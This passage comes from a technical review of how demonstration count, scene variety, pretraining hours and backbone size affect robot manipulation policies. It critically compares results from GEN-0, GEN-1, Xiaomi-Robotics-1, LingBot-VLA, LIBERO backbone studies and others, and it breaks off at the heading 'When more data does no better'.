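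In the same experiments, lower prediction error did not always mean better performance on the robot. LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters to save compute, gave the pouring policy a lower error than full training on held-back demonstrations (0.0049 against 0.0060), but a lower score on the robot (0.72 against 0.90). When places and objects increased together, the correlation between error and the pouring score was almost perfect, at −0.98. When only objects increased, it weakened to −0.73, partly because the error rose at 16 objects although the robot did better. Lin and colleagues ended up using prediction error mainly to spot policies with obvious faults.

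### How far the result extends

Each of these policies does one task of two or three steps, and none could follow an instruction to do something new. The tasks also allow some imprecision. Pulling a charger out doesn't require lining up its pins, and a trial still counted as a success if the gripper bumped the power strip. The study doesn't show how many rooms or demonstrations it would take to learn to plug the charger back in. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats precision as a largely separate problem from coping with new settings.

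Other work supports the main finding for broader policies. *π0.5* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, describes a household policy trained on data from 3 to 104 locations. According to *HubEgo-100K* (2026), which reviews this evidence, the number of training samples stayed fixed and performance in unseen homes generally rose with the number of locations. With 104 locations, the policy performed nearly as well as one trained in the test homes. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) spread a fixed 1,000 cup-stacking demonstrations over 10 to 1,000 simulated scenes, and success in new scenes rose steadily with the number of training scenes.

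The kind of variety also matters. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports that practising with one object in up to 16 scenes raised success in new scenes by 31 to 36.5 percentage points, depending on the training method. But with new objects, both methods at first did worse than the starting policy, and only one recovered as the number of scenes grew.

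*MolmoB0T* (2026) and Lin and colleagues agree that more demonstrations help when each place has only a few, though their results seem to conflict. *MolmoB0T*'s policies learned to pick up objects from simulated demonstrations alone. Performance improved when demonstrations increased from 10,000 to 50,000 in the same 5,000 virtual environments, but changing the number of environments while keeping 50,000 demonstrations had little effect. Across 5,000 environments, 50,000 demonstrations is only 10 each, well short of the 50 at which Lin and colleagues saw gains stop. In their pouring data from 32 places, going from about 4 to 14 demonstrations per place raised the score from 0.44 to 0.77.

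The weak effect of environments is harder to reconcile. *MolmoB0T* notes that each virtual environment has several rooms and that the pretrained vision model may already handle visual variety. The effect might appear with fewer environments than the team tested. The real-robot results also rest on only 30 trials per policy in a single room.

### An average over 327 papers

In *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, Sartor and Thompson (2024) pooled published results to look for a more general answer. They searched 327 papers for experiments that varied data, model size or compute and reported success rates. They fitted a separate curve to each experiment with at least three data points, then averaged the exponents.

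| What varied | Experiments | Mean exponent | Median exponent | Increase that halves the error, at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 131 | −0.28 | −0.22 | 24 times |
| Model size | 34 | −0.25 | −0.17 | 56 times |
| Compute | 24 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 736 times |

Data has by far the highest exponent in these figures and compute the lowest, but the compute row doesn't establish that compute helps least. All 24 of its experiments come from one paper, which varied how many times the policy passed over the same data. The largest used about 10^19 operations, about one ten-thousandth of the largest robot-specific effort in Epoch AI's count. The low exponent suggests that repetition soon stops helping, but it doesn't show what a much larger network would do.

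The data row also has problems. The fitted formula has three adjustable constants, so it can match three points almost exactly whether or not they follow a power law. One constant is a floor, so 24 times the data halves only the error above that floor. Sartor and Thompson also kept only exponents between 0 and −1, which excluded experiments where extra data did nothing or made things worse. The tasks also have little in common. A success rate for picking up a block and one for a long kitchen task are different measurements, and an average of their exponents doesn't predict either. Sartor and Thompson acknowledge that they had few data points and that the tasks varied in difficulty.

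Their claim that robot performance improves faster with scale than language performance is also weak. They compare exponents for robots' failure rates with exponents for language models' prediction error, and these two measures can fall at different speeds even for a single system.

Adding demonstrations reduces error more slowly on unfamiliar tasks than on tasks like those in training. The mean exponent for data was −0.39 on familiar tasks and −0.16 on unfamiliar ones, so halving the error would take about 6 times as many demonstrations on familiar tasks and nearly 90 times as many on unfamiliar ones. The two groups come from different experiments, so other differences between them may explain part of this gap. Still, it fits the finding that adding demonstrations is a slow way to prepare a robot for situations the demonstrations don't cover.

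### Which differences help

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, studied variety in pretraining data using AgiBot World, a dataset of over a million demonstrations from one model of two-armed robot in more than 100 real settings. They pretrained three versions of a policy called GO-1, each on a tenth of the data chosen in a different way, then post-trained each version on the same demonstrations of four tasks: wiping a table, folding shorts, pouring water and making a sandwich.

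Without pretraining, the average score was 0.28. Pretraining on data from a tenth of the settings raised it to 0.33, and using the tenth of the tasks most relevant to the tests raised it to 0.36. A random tenth of every task's demonstrations gave 0.46, even though only 59% of them involved the tested skills, against 71% for the most relevant tasks. Each score averages 120 trials, with a standard error of about 0.04 for the best version, so 0.33 and 0.36 are too close to rank. When the robot faced new objects and surroundings, restricting the settings lowered the score by 0.13 and restricting the tasks lowered it by 0.08. Shi and colleagues conclude that variety of scenes matters more than variety of skills, although this depends on a single random choice of settings.

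Once the data were varied, adding more demonstrations still helped, but slowly. The score rose from 0.47 with 100,000 pretraining demonstrations to 0.53 with 250,000 and 0.58 with a million. The fitted exponent is −0.08, so halving the remaining gap would take nearly 6,000 times as much data. One of the four points in that fit is a stand-in for no pretraining, and the other three imply a factor of about 1,000. Lin and colleagues needed only about three times as many places, but the results are not directly comparable because they added places to the data for the task itself, while Shi and colleagues added general experience and left the data for the test tasks unchanged.

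The variety of robots seems to matter less. Shi and colleagues compared two versions of another policy, one pretrained on AgiBot World, which uses a single kind of robot, and the other on Open X-Embodiment, which covers 22. They then trained both on a simulated arm that appears in Open X-Embodiment but not in AgiBot World. The Open X-Embodiment version did slightly better with 125 demonstrations per task, the two were equal at 250, and the AgiBot World version did better with more. This shows that a policy can adapt well to a robot absent from its pretraining data, but not that variety of robots does harm, because the datasets also differ in quality and consistency.

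Differences between the people who record demonstrations can make a policy worse. Flow matching and diffusion can cope with people taking different paths, but differences in speed cause more trouble. An action chunk has a fixed number of steps, so from the same camera image, a slow demonstrator's chunk may end halfway to a cup while a fast demonstrator's reaches it. The policy then has to learn two different chunks for the same movement.

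Shi and colleagues trained a small network to predict the typical speed from the camera images. They didn't set every recording to one speed, because a person has good reason to slow down when lining up a plug. For each training example, they took a longer or shorter stretch of the recording to match the predicted speed and resampled it to the standard number of movements. The average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, matching the result of using 2.5 times as much pretraining data. On wiping and sandwich-making, 60 corrected demonstrations beat 120 uncorrected ones. The method doesn't suit tasks such as table tennis, where the speed itself matters. Lin and colleagues had dealt with the problem when collecting data, by advising their demonstrators to work in similar ways and at a similar pace.

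### Choosing what to record next

Rooms differ in many ways at once, including lighting, table height and clutter, and studies disagree about which differences matter most. *What Matters in Learning from Large-Scale Datasets for Robot Manipulation* (Saxena et al., 2025) singles out camera positions and the arrangement of objects. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (Zha, Badithela et al., 2025) found that, for π0, new lighting, table surfaces, camera positions and clutter helped more than new object positions. The studies may disagree partly because a policy gains little from kinds of variety its earlier training already covered.

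Zha and colleagues therefore measure the benefit for each policy and task. They start with a small dataset in which some demonstrations vary the lighting, others the table height, and so on for up to eight factors. To assess lighting, they remove the demonstrations that vary it, add them back in a few steps, and train and test a policy at each step. They then fit a curve:

predicted success = 1 − a × (n + m)^b

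Here n is the number of demonstrations that vary the lighting, m is the number of all other demonstrations, and a and b are fitted constants, with b negative. If the curves predicted that 100 more demonstrations would add 20 percentage points for lighting but 5 for table height, the team would vary the lighting. In practice they usually group factors in pairs so they have fewer policies to train.

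In five simulated tasks, 100 extra demonstrations chosen this way brought average success to 67%. Spreading them equally over all factors gave 55%, and spending them on the factor where the policy performed worst gave 59%. So new data don't always help most where the policy is weakest. When no factor stood out, as in a simple pick-and-place task, spreading the demonstrations was better. On real robots the method beat the alternatives by up to 26%, but each policy was tested in only about 15 trials. The predictions also become less reliable as more new demonstrations are planned.

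The method trains a dozen policies to decide what people should record, using compute to save human effort. A variant saves more effort by drawing the curves without robot trials. It compares the policy's internal features for training images with those for images from the target setting. In simulation, the variant did about as well as the full method.

A team with a limited budget should therefore prioritize new places and objects, and add demonstrations of each only until they stop helping. In the tasks Lin and colleagues studied, that happened at about 50 demonstrations per place, though harder tasks may need more. A dataset's size in hours is also a poor guide to its value. A hundred thousand hours from a few hundred workstations would take as much compute to process as the same number from tens of thousands of homes, but the data from homes would probably produce a policy that works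 much better in an unfamiliar kitchen.

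## What has training on tens or hundreds of thousands of hours shown?

Lin and colleagues trained each policy on a few thousand demonstrations of a single task. Since November 2025, several companies have pretrained policies for many tasks on 20,000 to more than 500,000 hours of recordings. Their policies improved as the datasets grew, and none of these companies has reported a point where the gains stop. The cause of the gains is harder to identify, because a company that doubles its data often also enlarges the network, trains for longer and improves its methods. Most of the evidence comes from four systems.

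| System | Pretraining data | What the developers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA | 20,000 hours from robots steered by people | 3,000 to 20,000 hours | Success rose throughout |
| GEN-0 | 270,000 hours from homes, warehouses and workplaces | Amount of data; models of 1, 6 and 7 billion parameters | More data helped; the smallest model stalled |
| GEN-1 | Over 500,000 hours from people wearing recording devices | GEN-1 against GEN-0 and against no pretraining | 99% average success, against 64% and 19% |
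| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 100,000 hours from handheld grippers | 2,500 to 20,000 hours; models of 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters | More data and larger models both helped |

### LingBot-VLA: more robot hours, low success

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, describe LingBot-VLA, which the company Robbyant pretrained on teleoperated recordings from nine kinds of two-armed robot. To measure the effect of data, they pretrained versions on 3,000 to 20,000 hours and tested them on 25 tasks with three kinds of robot. Average success rose throughout this range and showed no sign of levelling off. The trend was roughly the same on each robot.

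The final model's success rate was still low. Wu and colleagues post-trained it on the full benchmark of 100 tasks, using 130 demonstrations of each task per robot. They then ran 15 trials of each task on each robot, allowing three minutes per trial to finish all the steps. The best version succeeded in 17% of trials and completed 35% of the steps on average. On one of the four robots, it completed one task in all 15 trials but never completed roughly half of the others. The curve was still rising at 20,000 hours, but it therefore gives little idea of how many hours of data a robot would need to work reliably.

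The tasks were hard for other models too. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded in 13% of trials after the same post-training. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 14% on one robot and 3 to 6% on the other three. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to GR00T's pretraining data, which included many recordings from that robot. If they are right, an hour of data from the robot that will do the task helps more than an hour from another robot.

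### GEN-0: data that a small model couldn't use

Generalist AI varied both model size and data for GEN-0. To compare sizes, it tracked how well each model predicted the movements in a long task that was absent from its training data. As the second section described, the 1-billion-parameter model stalled on this measure while the larger ones kept improving.

Generalist AI likens the stall to ossification, a term from language-model research for a network whose parameters settle during long training until new data barely improve it. The formula from the first section predicts a similar curve without any such mechanism. As data accumulate, the data term shrinks towards zero and the error levels off at the floor plus the model term, which is larger for a small network. Under either explanation, a developer with this much data needs a larger network to benefit from it. The company reports no model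 between 1 and 6 billion parameters, so the size needed is unclear. The finding is also based on prediction error rather than robot trials of the different sizes.

The chart behind this result shows compute relative to the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter model, which is set to 1.0. Readers can still see how fast the error falls as compute grows, because rescaling an axis doesn't change the slope of a power law. But 1.0 might stand for 10^22 operations or 10^24, so they can't use the chart to work out how many operations a given level of skill requires, which they would need for a forecast based on training compute.

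To measure the effect of data, Generalist AI pretrained models on subsets of different sizes, then post-trained them on 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food. More pretraining data reduced the error on all 16. The company fitted the results with a power law:

L(D) = (Dc / D)^α

L is the prediction error after post-training, D is the number of recorded movement sequences in the pretraining data, and Dc and α are fitted constants. The amount of post-training data stays fixed. This equation is only the data term of the first section's formula, with no floor.

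Generalist AI uses the formula to predict how well a model would handle clothes after pretraining on a billion sequences. The formula has no error floor, so it implies that enough data would remove all error. Its predictions are therefore likely to be too optimistic far beyond the data used to fit it.

The company also ran blind comparisons between policies on real robots to test the effect of data. After post-training on 5.6 hours of task data, policies with more pretraining succeeded more often. The highest success rates, up to 99% in some cases, required the full pretraining dataset and all of the more than 550 hours of task data. So as of November 2025, broad pretraining could not yet replace training on the task itself.

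Generalist AI also concludes that the quality and diversity of data matter more than volume. Its published evidence compares eight pretraining datasets from different suppliers, some limited to specific tasks and others covering whatever people happened to do. Within each group of test tasks, the error was less than 5% higher with the worst dataset than with the best. The company doesn't give the datasets' sizes, so the comparison can't show whether diversity matters more than volume. The ranking also depends on the measure. One dataset had the highest prediction error on two of the three groups of tasks, but also the best score on two of the three by reverse KL, which penalises movements unlike the recorded ones more than it penalises missing alternatives.

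### GEN-1: what the jump to 99% leaves open

Generalist announced GEN-1 in April 2026. The model was pretrained on data from people wearing low-cost recording devices, with no robot data, so when it learns its first task on a robot, it is also learning to control that robot. The company used about one hour of robot data per task.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
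| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The headline averages match these three tasks, and Generalist acknowledges that some other tasks it tried fell short of 99%.

GEN-0 scored 19% without pretraining and 64% with it, which is good evidence that a robot can benefit from data recorded without a robot. But pretraining adds both data and compute, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

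The rise from 64% to 99% is harder to interpret because Generalist did more than add data and compute between the two models. It also made pretraining more efficient, changed the post-training, used reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, added human guidance and altered how the model runs on the robot. The company says GEN-1 is more accurately described as a system than as a model.

A rough calculation suggests that the extra recordings were not the main cause. The dataset about doubled, while the average failure rate fell from 36% to 1%. For data alone to explain that drop, the failure rate would have to follow a power law with an exponent steeper than −5. The steepest exponent Lin and colleagues measured was −0.84, for adding new places, which helps more than adding hours in the same ones. Compute may have grown much more than the data, but Generalist doesn't say by how much.

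Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* followed in August 2026. The company had begun pretraining this model alongside GEN-1 and continued for more than eight months. GEN-1.5 can attempt a new task, with no change to its parameters, after receiving a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds as part of its input. Across ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet, it succeeded in 59% of trials on average. After ten training steps on five minutes of demonstrations per task, average success rose to 83%. Those steps changed the parameters by less than 0.15%, so most of the ability these tasks require probably came from pretraining.

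The task data behind the company's main results fell from more than 550 hours for GEN-0 to about an hour for GEN-1 and five minutes for GEN-1.5. The GEN-1.5 figure is for simpler tasks and a lower success rate, so the three are not strictly comparable. If the trend extends to harder tasks, a business with a new job for a robot would need to record very little data itself, and the shortage would mostly be of broad pretraining data.

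Generalist reports that GEN-1.5's prediction error is still falling and that it can't yet tell where the gains will end. But during those eight months, it increased the data and compute and also changed the architecture and algorithms. The falling error shows that the combination works, but not which of the changes were necessary.

### Xiaomi-Robotics-1: data and size tested separately

Xiaomi's experiments come closest to separating the effects of data and model size. Xiaomi Robotics recorded its 100,000 hours in more than 1,700 settings, including homes, shops and factories. A vision-language model took about two weeks to describe what happened in all the clips. But the scaling experiments used only about 20,000 of those hours because the compute budget was limited.

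The team trained the 5.1-billion-parameter model on four amounts of data, from 2,500 to 20,000 hours, and trained the smaller and larger models on the full 20,000. After identical post-training, each policy had to put away shoes, pack a bag, organise a table and tidy a sofa. The post-training data included these tasks, but the tests used new rooms and objects.

| Parameters | Hours of pretraining data | Average success |
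|---|---|---|
| 5.1 billion | None | 26% |
| 5.1 billion | 2,500 | 53% |
| 5.1 billion | 10,000 | 69% |
| 5.1 billion | 20,000 | 75% |
| 2.6 billion | 20,000 | 61% |
| 10.5 billion | 20,000 | 79% |

With 2,500 and 5,000 hours, the error on held-back recordings fell at first and then rose as training continued. This is overfitting, in which a network learns the quirks of its training examples rather than the patterns they share. Xiaomi Robotics stopped those runs early. More passes through the same recordings made predictions worse, so data limited the policy at this scale.

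The error fell throughout training with both 10,000 and 20,000 hours of recordings, and it fell faster with 20,000. For a given model and batch size, each training step takes about the same amount of compute whatever the size of the dataset. The comparison therefore comes close to the test proposed in the first section, which replaces repeated recordings with new ones while keeping compute fixed. The new recordings helped, as the data explanation predicts. But neither curve had flattened, so using more compute to train for longer would probably have reduced the error further too.

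Prediction error differed more between amounts of data than between model sizes, so Xiaomi Robotics suggests that data is the main bottleneck. The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models* reports that more data brought much bigger gains than more compute, and that the robot trials showed the same pattern.

The robot trials don't support that. Success rose by 22 percentage points when the data grew from 2,500 to 20,000 hours, which is three doublings, or about 7 points per doubling. It rose by 18 points when the model grew from 2.6 to 10.5 billion parameters, which is two doublings, or about 9 points per doubling. The Decoder attributes a rise from about 25% to 75% to data, but more than half of that rise came between no pretraining on movements and the smallest amount.

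The results don't clearly show whether more data or a larger model helps more, because the differences are small for the likely number of trials. The three model sizes put away shoes successfully in 58%, 75% and 92% of trials, which would fit 7, 9 and 11 successes out of 12. If each policy had about 50 trials over the four tasks, its average success rate would have a standard error of about 6 points. The last doubling of data added 6 points and the last doubling of model size added 4, so either gain could be due to chance.

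Xiaomi Robotics also taught the finished model four new tasks, including refilling a printer and loading a washing machine. With 36 hours of demonstrations in total, it succeeded in 75% of trials, compared with 40% for π0.5. Xiaomi Robotics reports that π0.5 reached 53% with four times as many demonstrations, so better pretraining helped more here than extra task data. But the two models differ in design as well as data, and each result comes from 40 trials. Success rates also depend heavily on the test. π0.5 scored 13% in the LingBot-VLA comparison, and Xiaomi's model succeeded in 14% of trials on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark.

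### Newer systems without scaling curves

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a general policy that matches versions trained for single tasks. The policy also let a robot fold laundry even though the training data had no examples of that robot doing so. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the model has a 4-billion-parameter backbone and an 860-million-parameter action expert. The action expert is the same size as in the earlier π∗0.6, and the company credits its training recipe more than the architecture. This suggests that robot policies can improve without growing much.

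According to The Decoder, critics questioned whether π0.7 had generalised or had recalled similar examples from its training data. Recall becomes harder to rule out as datasets grow. When GEN-1.5 used a dustpan to lift a block into a bowl, after demonstrations that showed only a brush, Generalist searched the text labels of 1.9 million scenes for similar activities. It found nothing close, but the search could have missed movements that the labels didn't describe.

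In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers, who can upload their own data and adapt them (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). The company says its newest model needs less data for this. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) similarly reports that the version of Google DeepMind's model that runs on the robot itself can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. Parada gives no training hours, model sizes or scaling curve, so it is unclear how much data or compute went into training the model. Dyna Robotics (2026) does claim a scaling law, based on more than a million hours of first-person video of people.

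### Is robotics still limited by data?

Generalist AI said in its GEN-0 announcement that robotics is "no longer limited by data", which seems to contradict Xiaomi's conclusion. But under the formula from the first section, the two companies could both be right, because they had very different amounts of data.

In an invented example, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 2,500 hours of recordings has a floor of 0.10, a model term of 0.08 and a data term of 0.32. Both exponents are 0.5, as in the first section's example, so quadrupling the parameters halves the model term, and quadrupling the data halves the data term.

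| Hours of data | Error | Error with four times the parameters | Error with four times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| 40,000 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 640,000 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

With 2,500 hours, extra data reduces the error four times as much as extra parameters do, but with 640,000 hours extra parameters have the advantage. Xiaomi's smallest datasets resemble the first row, where the network has too few recordings to learn from. GEN-0's 1-billion-parameter model resembles the last row, where the network has more recordings than it can use. In that case, enlarging the network would make new recordings more valuable again, because the data term would account for a larger share of the remaining error.

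None of the four systems has a published fit of both terms, so the real crossover could be far from 40,000 hours. It would also depend on how varied the data is. A hundred thousand hours of near-identical recordings might leave a network short of examples when 10,000 varied hours would not.

Taken literally, the claim that data is no longer a limit is too strong even for Generalist AI. Its results improved with more data on every set of tasks, and it roughly doubled its dataset within five months. It is more plausible that a company able to record 10,000 hours a week can collect data fast enough to make larger models worthwhile, but this does not apply to a laboratory with a few thousand hours.

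Xiaomi had the opposite problem in its scaling experiments, where it had too little compute to include 80,000 hours of its recordings. But the missing compute was small by the standards of language models. Under the assumptions of the worked example in the second section, training a 5-billion-parameter model on ten passes through all 100,000 hours, with ten examples from each second of recording, would take 6.5 × 10^23 operations, which is less than 1% of 10^26. A laboratory that trains frontier language models could run that experiment now if it had the recordings.

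## Do larger models help when the robot data stays the same?

If a lack of compute limits robots, a larger network should do better with the same demonstrations. GEN-0 and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 improved with size, but the largest of those models had 10.5 billion parameters. In November 2026, Yu and colleagues tested backbones of up to 552 billion parameters in the study that produced the charger robot described in the first section. On one set of simulated tasks, their largest backbone needed a fifth as many demonstrations to match the smallest. Other teams have reduced the demonstrations needed by similar amounts by training small backbones differently, so size may not be the main reason.

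### One action generator, six backbones

A larger backbone may help a policy learn more from the same robot data if its extra parameters are trained on that data. A frozen backbone can contribute only what it has already learned, mostly from images and text. Yu and colleagues tested whether a larger frozen backbone helps, partly because GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, had shown some ability to control robots without robot training.

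The researchers used five backbones with 2 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3-VL and Cosmos-Reason2 families, plus DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion. They froze each backbone and attached the same action generator, starting from the same random parameters each time. Within each benchmark, every policy trained on the same demonstrations for the same number of steps.

The main comparison used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks for one robot arm. Its Goal tasks share a scene but give the robot different goals, and its Long tasks require several steps in sequence. Each success rate below comes from 500 trials. The three smaller backbones are all Cosmos-Reason2 models.

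| Tasks | Demonstrations per task | 2 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion | 552 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 5 | 39.4% | 60.6% | 61.2% | 77.4% |
| Goal | 10 | 55.0% | 70.0% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| Goal | 25 | 85.2% | 83.0% | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| Goal | 50 | 85.6% | 88.6% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Long | 5 | 24.0% | 40.0% | 37.6% | 62.2% |
| Long | 10 | 56.0% | 65.2% | 66.4% | 75.0% |
| Long | 25 | 69.6% | 65.6% | 83.6% | 84.6% |
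| Long | 50 | 82.4% | 87.2% | 83.8% | 86.8% |

On the Goal tasks, the largest backbone scored 87.8% with 10 demonstrations, and the smallest scored 85.6% with 50. The two-point gap could easily be chance, so it is safer to call this a tie. The largest backbone did better when Yu and colleagues changed the objects or surroundings without retraining, succeeding in 45.1% of trials against 31.3% for the best smaller backbone. The gain was smaller on five simulated tasks for two dexterous hands, at 42% against 38%, or 24% against 22% with more of the scene randomised.

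### What a larger backbone is worth in demonstrations

In the headline result, the largest backbone had 276 times as many parameters as the smallest and needed a fifth as many demonstrations. If the number of demonstrations needed follows a power law in backbone size, a backbone ten times as large would need about half as many.

However, the smallest backbone did almost as well on the Goal tasks with 25 demonstrations as with 50, and the saving is only 2.5-fold when measured against 25. A steadier method is to estimate how many demonstrations the 2-billion-parameter Cosmos-Reason2 backbone would need to match a success rate that the largest backbone reached. The table does this by interpolating between the amounts tested. It includes RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, where the tests used kitchens absent from the training data.

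| Benchmark | Success rate | Demonstrations, 552 billion | Demonstrations, 2 billion (estimate) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Goal | 77.4% | 5 | 20 | 4 times |
| LIBERO Long | 62.2% | 5 | 15 | 3 times |
| LIBERO Long | 75.0% | 10 | 33 | 3.3 times |
| RoboCasa | 30.7% | 30 | 48 | 1.6 times |

At these rates, a team using a tenfold larger backbone would need between a sixth and two-fifths fewer demonstrations. That is still useful to a robotics team, because the company that trained the backbone has already paid for the compute, while the team must record every demonstration itself.

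Part of the larger backbone's advantage on LIBERO is that it needs fewer training steps. Every policy in the comparison trained for 5,000 steps, which was too few for the small backbone. With five demonstrations of each Goal task, the small backbone's success rate rose from 39% to 70% when training continued to 40,000 steps. The largest backbone stayed at about 77% however long it trained, so the gap shrank from 38 points to about 8. On the Long tasks, the largest backbone also improved with more training, and at 20,000 steps it still led by 21 points.

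It is also unclear whether a large backbone helps less when a team has many demonstrations. On LIBERO, the largest backbone's lead shrank as demonstrations increased, and the 8-billion backbone matched it with 50 demonstrations of each Long task. On RoboCasa, its lead over the best smaller backbone grew from about 5 points with 30 demonstrations to 9 with 100. The results differ partly because success on LIBERO approaches 100%, which leaves little room for a lead. On LIBERO's Goal tasks, the largest backbone failed about a third as often as the smallest with both 5 and 50 demonstrations, so its advantage in failure rate didn't shrink. But on the Long tasks, it went from failing half as often as the smallest to three-quarters as often.

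### Is size the cause?

If parameter count explained the improvement, success should also rise between 2 and 32 billion parameters. It does on standard LIBERO with all the demonstrations, from about 91% to 94% in both the Cosmos-Reason2 and Qwen3-VL families. Under changed conditions, success does not rise consistently with size. The Cosmos-Reason2 models scored 23%, 31% and 30% from smallest to largest, and Qwen3-VL fell from 29% at 2 billion parameters to 23% at 32 billion. On RoboCasa with 100 demonstrations, the four smaller backbones tested all scored between 43% and 46%, while the DeepSeek model reached 55%.

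A jump after a flat stretch suggests that something besides size changed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash differs from the other models in design and training data. It also turns each RoboCasa observation into 568 tokens, while the others use 212, so the action generator may receive finer visual detail. It is also a mixture of experts, which activates only a fraction of its parameters for each token. Yu and colleagues didn't test these differences separately, and they trained each policy only once.

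Freezing the backbones may also have limited the performance of the small ones. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned nine vision-language models into robot policies. Freezing the image encoder sharply reduced success in all three models where they tried it. They then trained one model's encoder to predict robot movements from real photographs before freezing it, and success in a simulated test rose from 28% to 46%. Their explanation is that features suited to answering questions about a picture lack the detail needed to control an arm.

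*Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a useful comparison because it also used five demonstrations per LIBERO task, with a 2-billion-parameter backbone.

| Policy, with five demonstrations per task | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, frozen | 70.6% | 39.6% |
| 2 billion, trained on the demonstrations | 76.4% | 70.6% |
| 2 billion, pretrained on other robot data, then trained on the demonstrations | 92.8% | 74.4% |
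| 552 billion, frozen (Yu and colleagues) | 77.4% | 62.2% |

With longer training, the frozen 552-billion-parameter backbone reached 72% on the Long tasks, about the same as an unfrozen 2-billion-parameter backbone. Adding robot pretraining gave even better results on the Goal tasks. The two studies used different training schedules, and Wang and colleagues trained a single policy on all 40 LIBERO tasks, so differences of a few points aren't meaningful. But the main saving in ScaleVLA doesn't seem to require such a large backbone.

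*How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (Chand and Villa Floran, 2026) compares π0 with π0.5, which has the same architecture and differs mainly in pretraining. π0.5 needed two to five times fewer demonstrations to match π0 on LIBERO. Better pretraining therefore reduced the need for demonstrations about as much as the largest backbone did for Yu and colleagues.

### The charger again

The charger trials provide a similar comparison, because their robot-pretrained backbone came from π0.5. Besides the ten trials per policy described in the first section, Yu and colleagues ran fifteen with the charger or the power strip moved.

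| Backbone | Usual layout | Changed layout | Median time to insert the plug, when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2, 2 billion | 4 of 10 | 5 of 15 | 86 seconds |
| π0.5 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 15 | 81 seconds |
| DeepSeek, 552 billion | 9 of 10 | 8 of 15 | 58 seconds |

Over all 25 trials, the largest backbone succeeded 17 times and the 2-billion-parameter one 9 times. If the two policies were equally good, a gap that wide would appear about 5% of the time. The π0.5 backbone succeeded 15 times, and the differences between it and the largest backbone, 17 against 15 and 9 against 8, are too small to show which policy is better. The insertion times are more suggestive. In the usual layout, every failure came during insertion, and the largest backbone's successful insertions were about 30% faster, so its features may help most when the plug has to line up with the socket.

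The comparison also put π0.5 at a disadvantage, because Yu and colleagues froze its backbone and replaced its action generator with an untrained one. Chand and Villa Floran found that freezing the backbone cut π0.5's success on the LIBERO Long tasks from 98% to 47%, even with its original action generator. Yu and colleagues didn't test π0.5 with all its weights trained on the charger demonstrations, and that version might have beaten the 552-billion-parameter backbone.

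Using the largest backbone increased the hardware needed more than it increased the delay. On RoboCasa it took 216 milliseconds to produce an action chunk, compared with 115 for the 2-billion Cosmos-Reason2 model. The action generator accounted for about 70 milliseconds of each. But the largest backbone ran on four H200 data-centre chips and the small one on a single chip, so each chunk took about 7.5 times as much chip time. On the charger robot, where the measurement includes communication with the server, the delay was 384 milliseconds for the largest backbone and 311 for the small one. The slower policy still finished the task sooner because it wasted less time at the socket.

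### When a larger policy does no better

Comparisons within one model family show the effect of size more clearly, and in several of them larger models did only slightly better, if at all. Zhang and colleagues trained all the parameters of four Qwen3-VL models on three simulated benchmarks.

| Parameters | Calvin (tasks completed out of 5) | SimplerEnv | LIBERO Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 4.14 | 49% | 56% |
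| 4 billion | 3.94 | 56% | 44% |
| 8 billion | 4.04 | 58% | 46% |
| 30 billion | 4.08 | 45% | 47% |

The 30-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts that activates only about 3 billion parameters at a time, but the other three models show no consistent trend with size either. The smallest model in the study, Kosmos-2 with 1.7 billion parameters, tied for the best SimplerEnv score. Scores on question-answering tests predicted success on Calvin but not on the other two benchmarks. Vision-language pretraining did matter, since scores on Calvin and SimplerEnv fell sharply without it.

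In *What Makes an Efficient VLA?*, Sun, Xia and colleagues (2026) enlarged the language model, the image encoder and the action generator one at a time. Increasing the language model from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters raised the success rate by less than 2 percentage points, and a 7-billion version did no better than the 3-billion one. Enlarging any of the three parts stopped helping at a total of about 3.75 billion parameters. Copying the language model's last four layers into the action generator, instead of starting it from random numbers, added no parameters but raised success from 73% to 80%. They warn that their benchmark consists of short simulated tasks and that larger models might still help on longer or more precise ones.

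Results on real robots have also been mixed. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) compares three backbones and reports that larger ones were not always better. Gemma 4 did well on the more structured tasks, but only PaliGemma2 ever folded a shirt.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the gains from larger models in GEN-0 and Xiaomi-Robotics-1, because those models trained on thousands of hours of recordings. A LIBERO set has only about 400 demonstrations, so the amount of data probably limits performance there more than model size does.

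### When more data does no better

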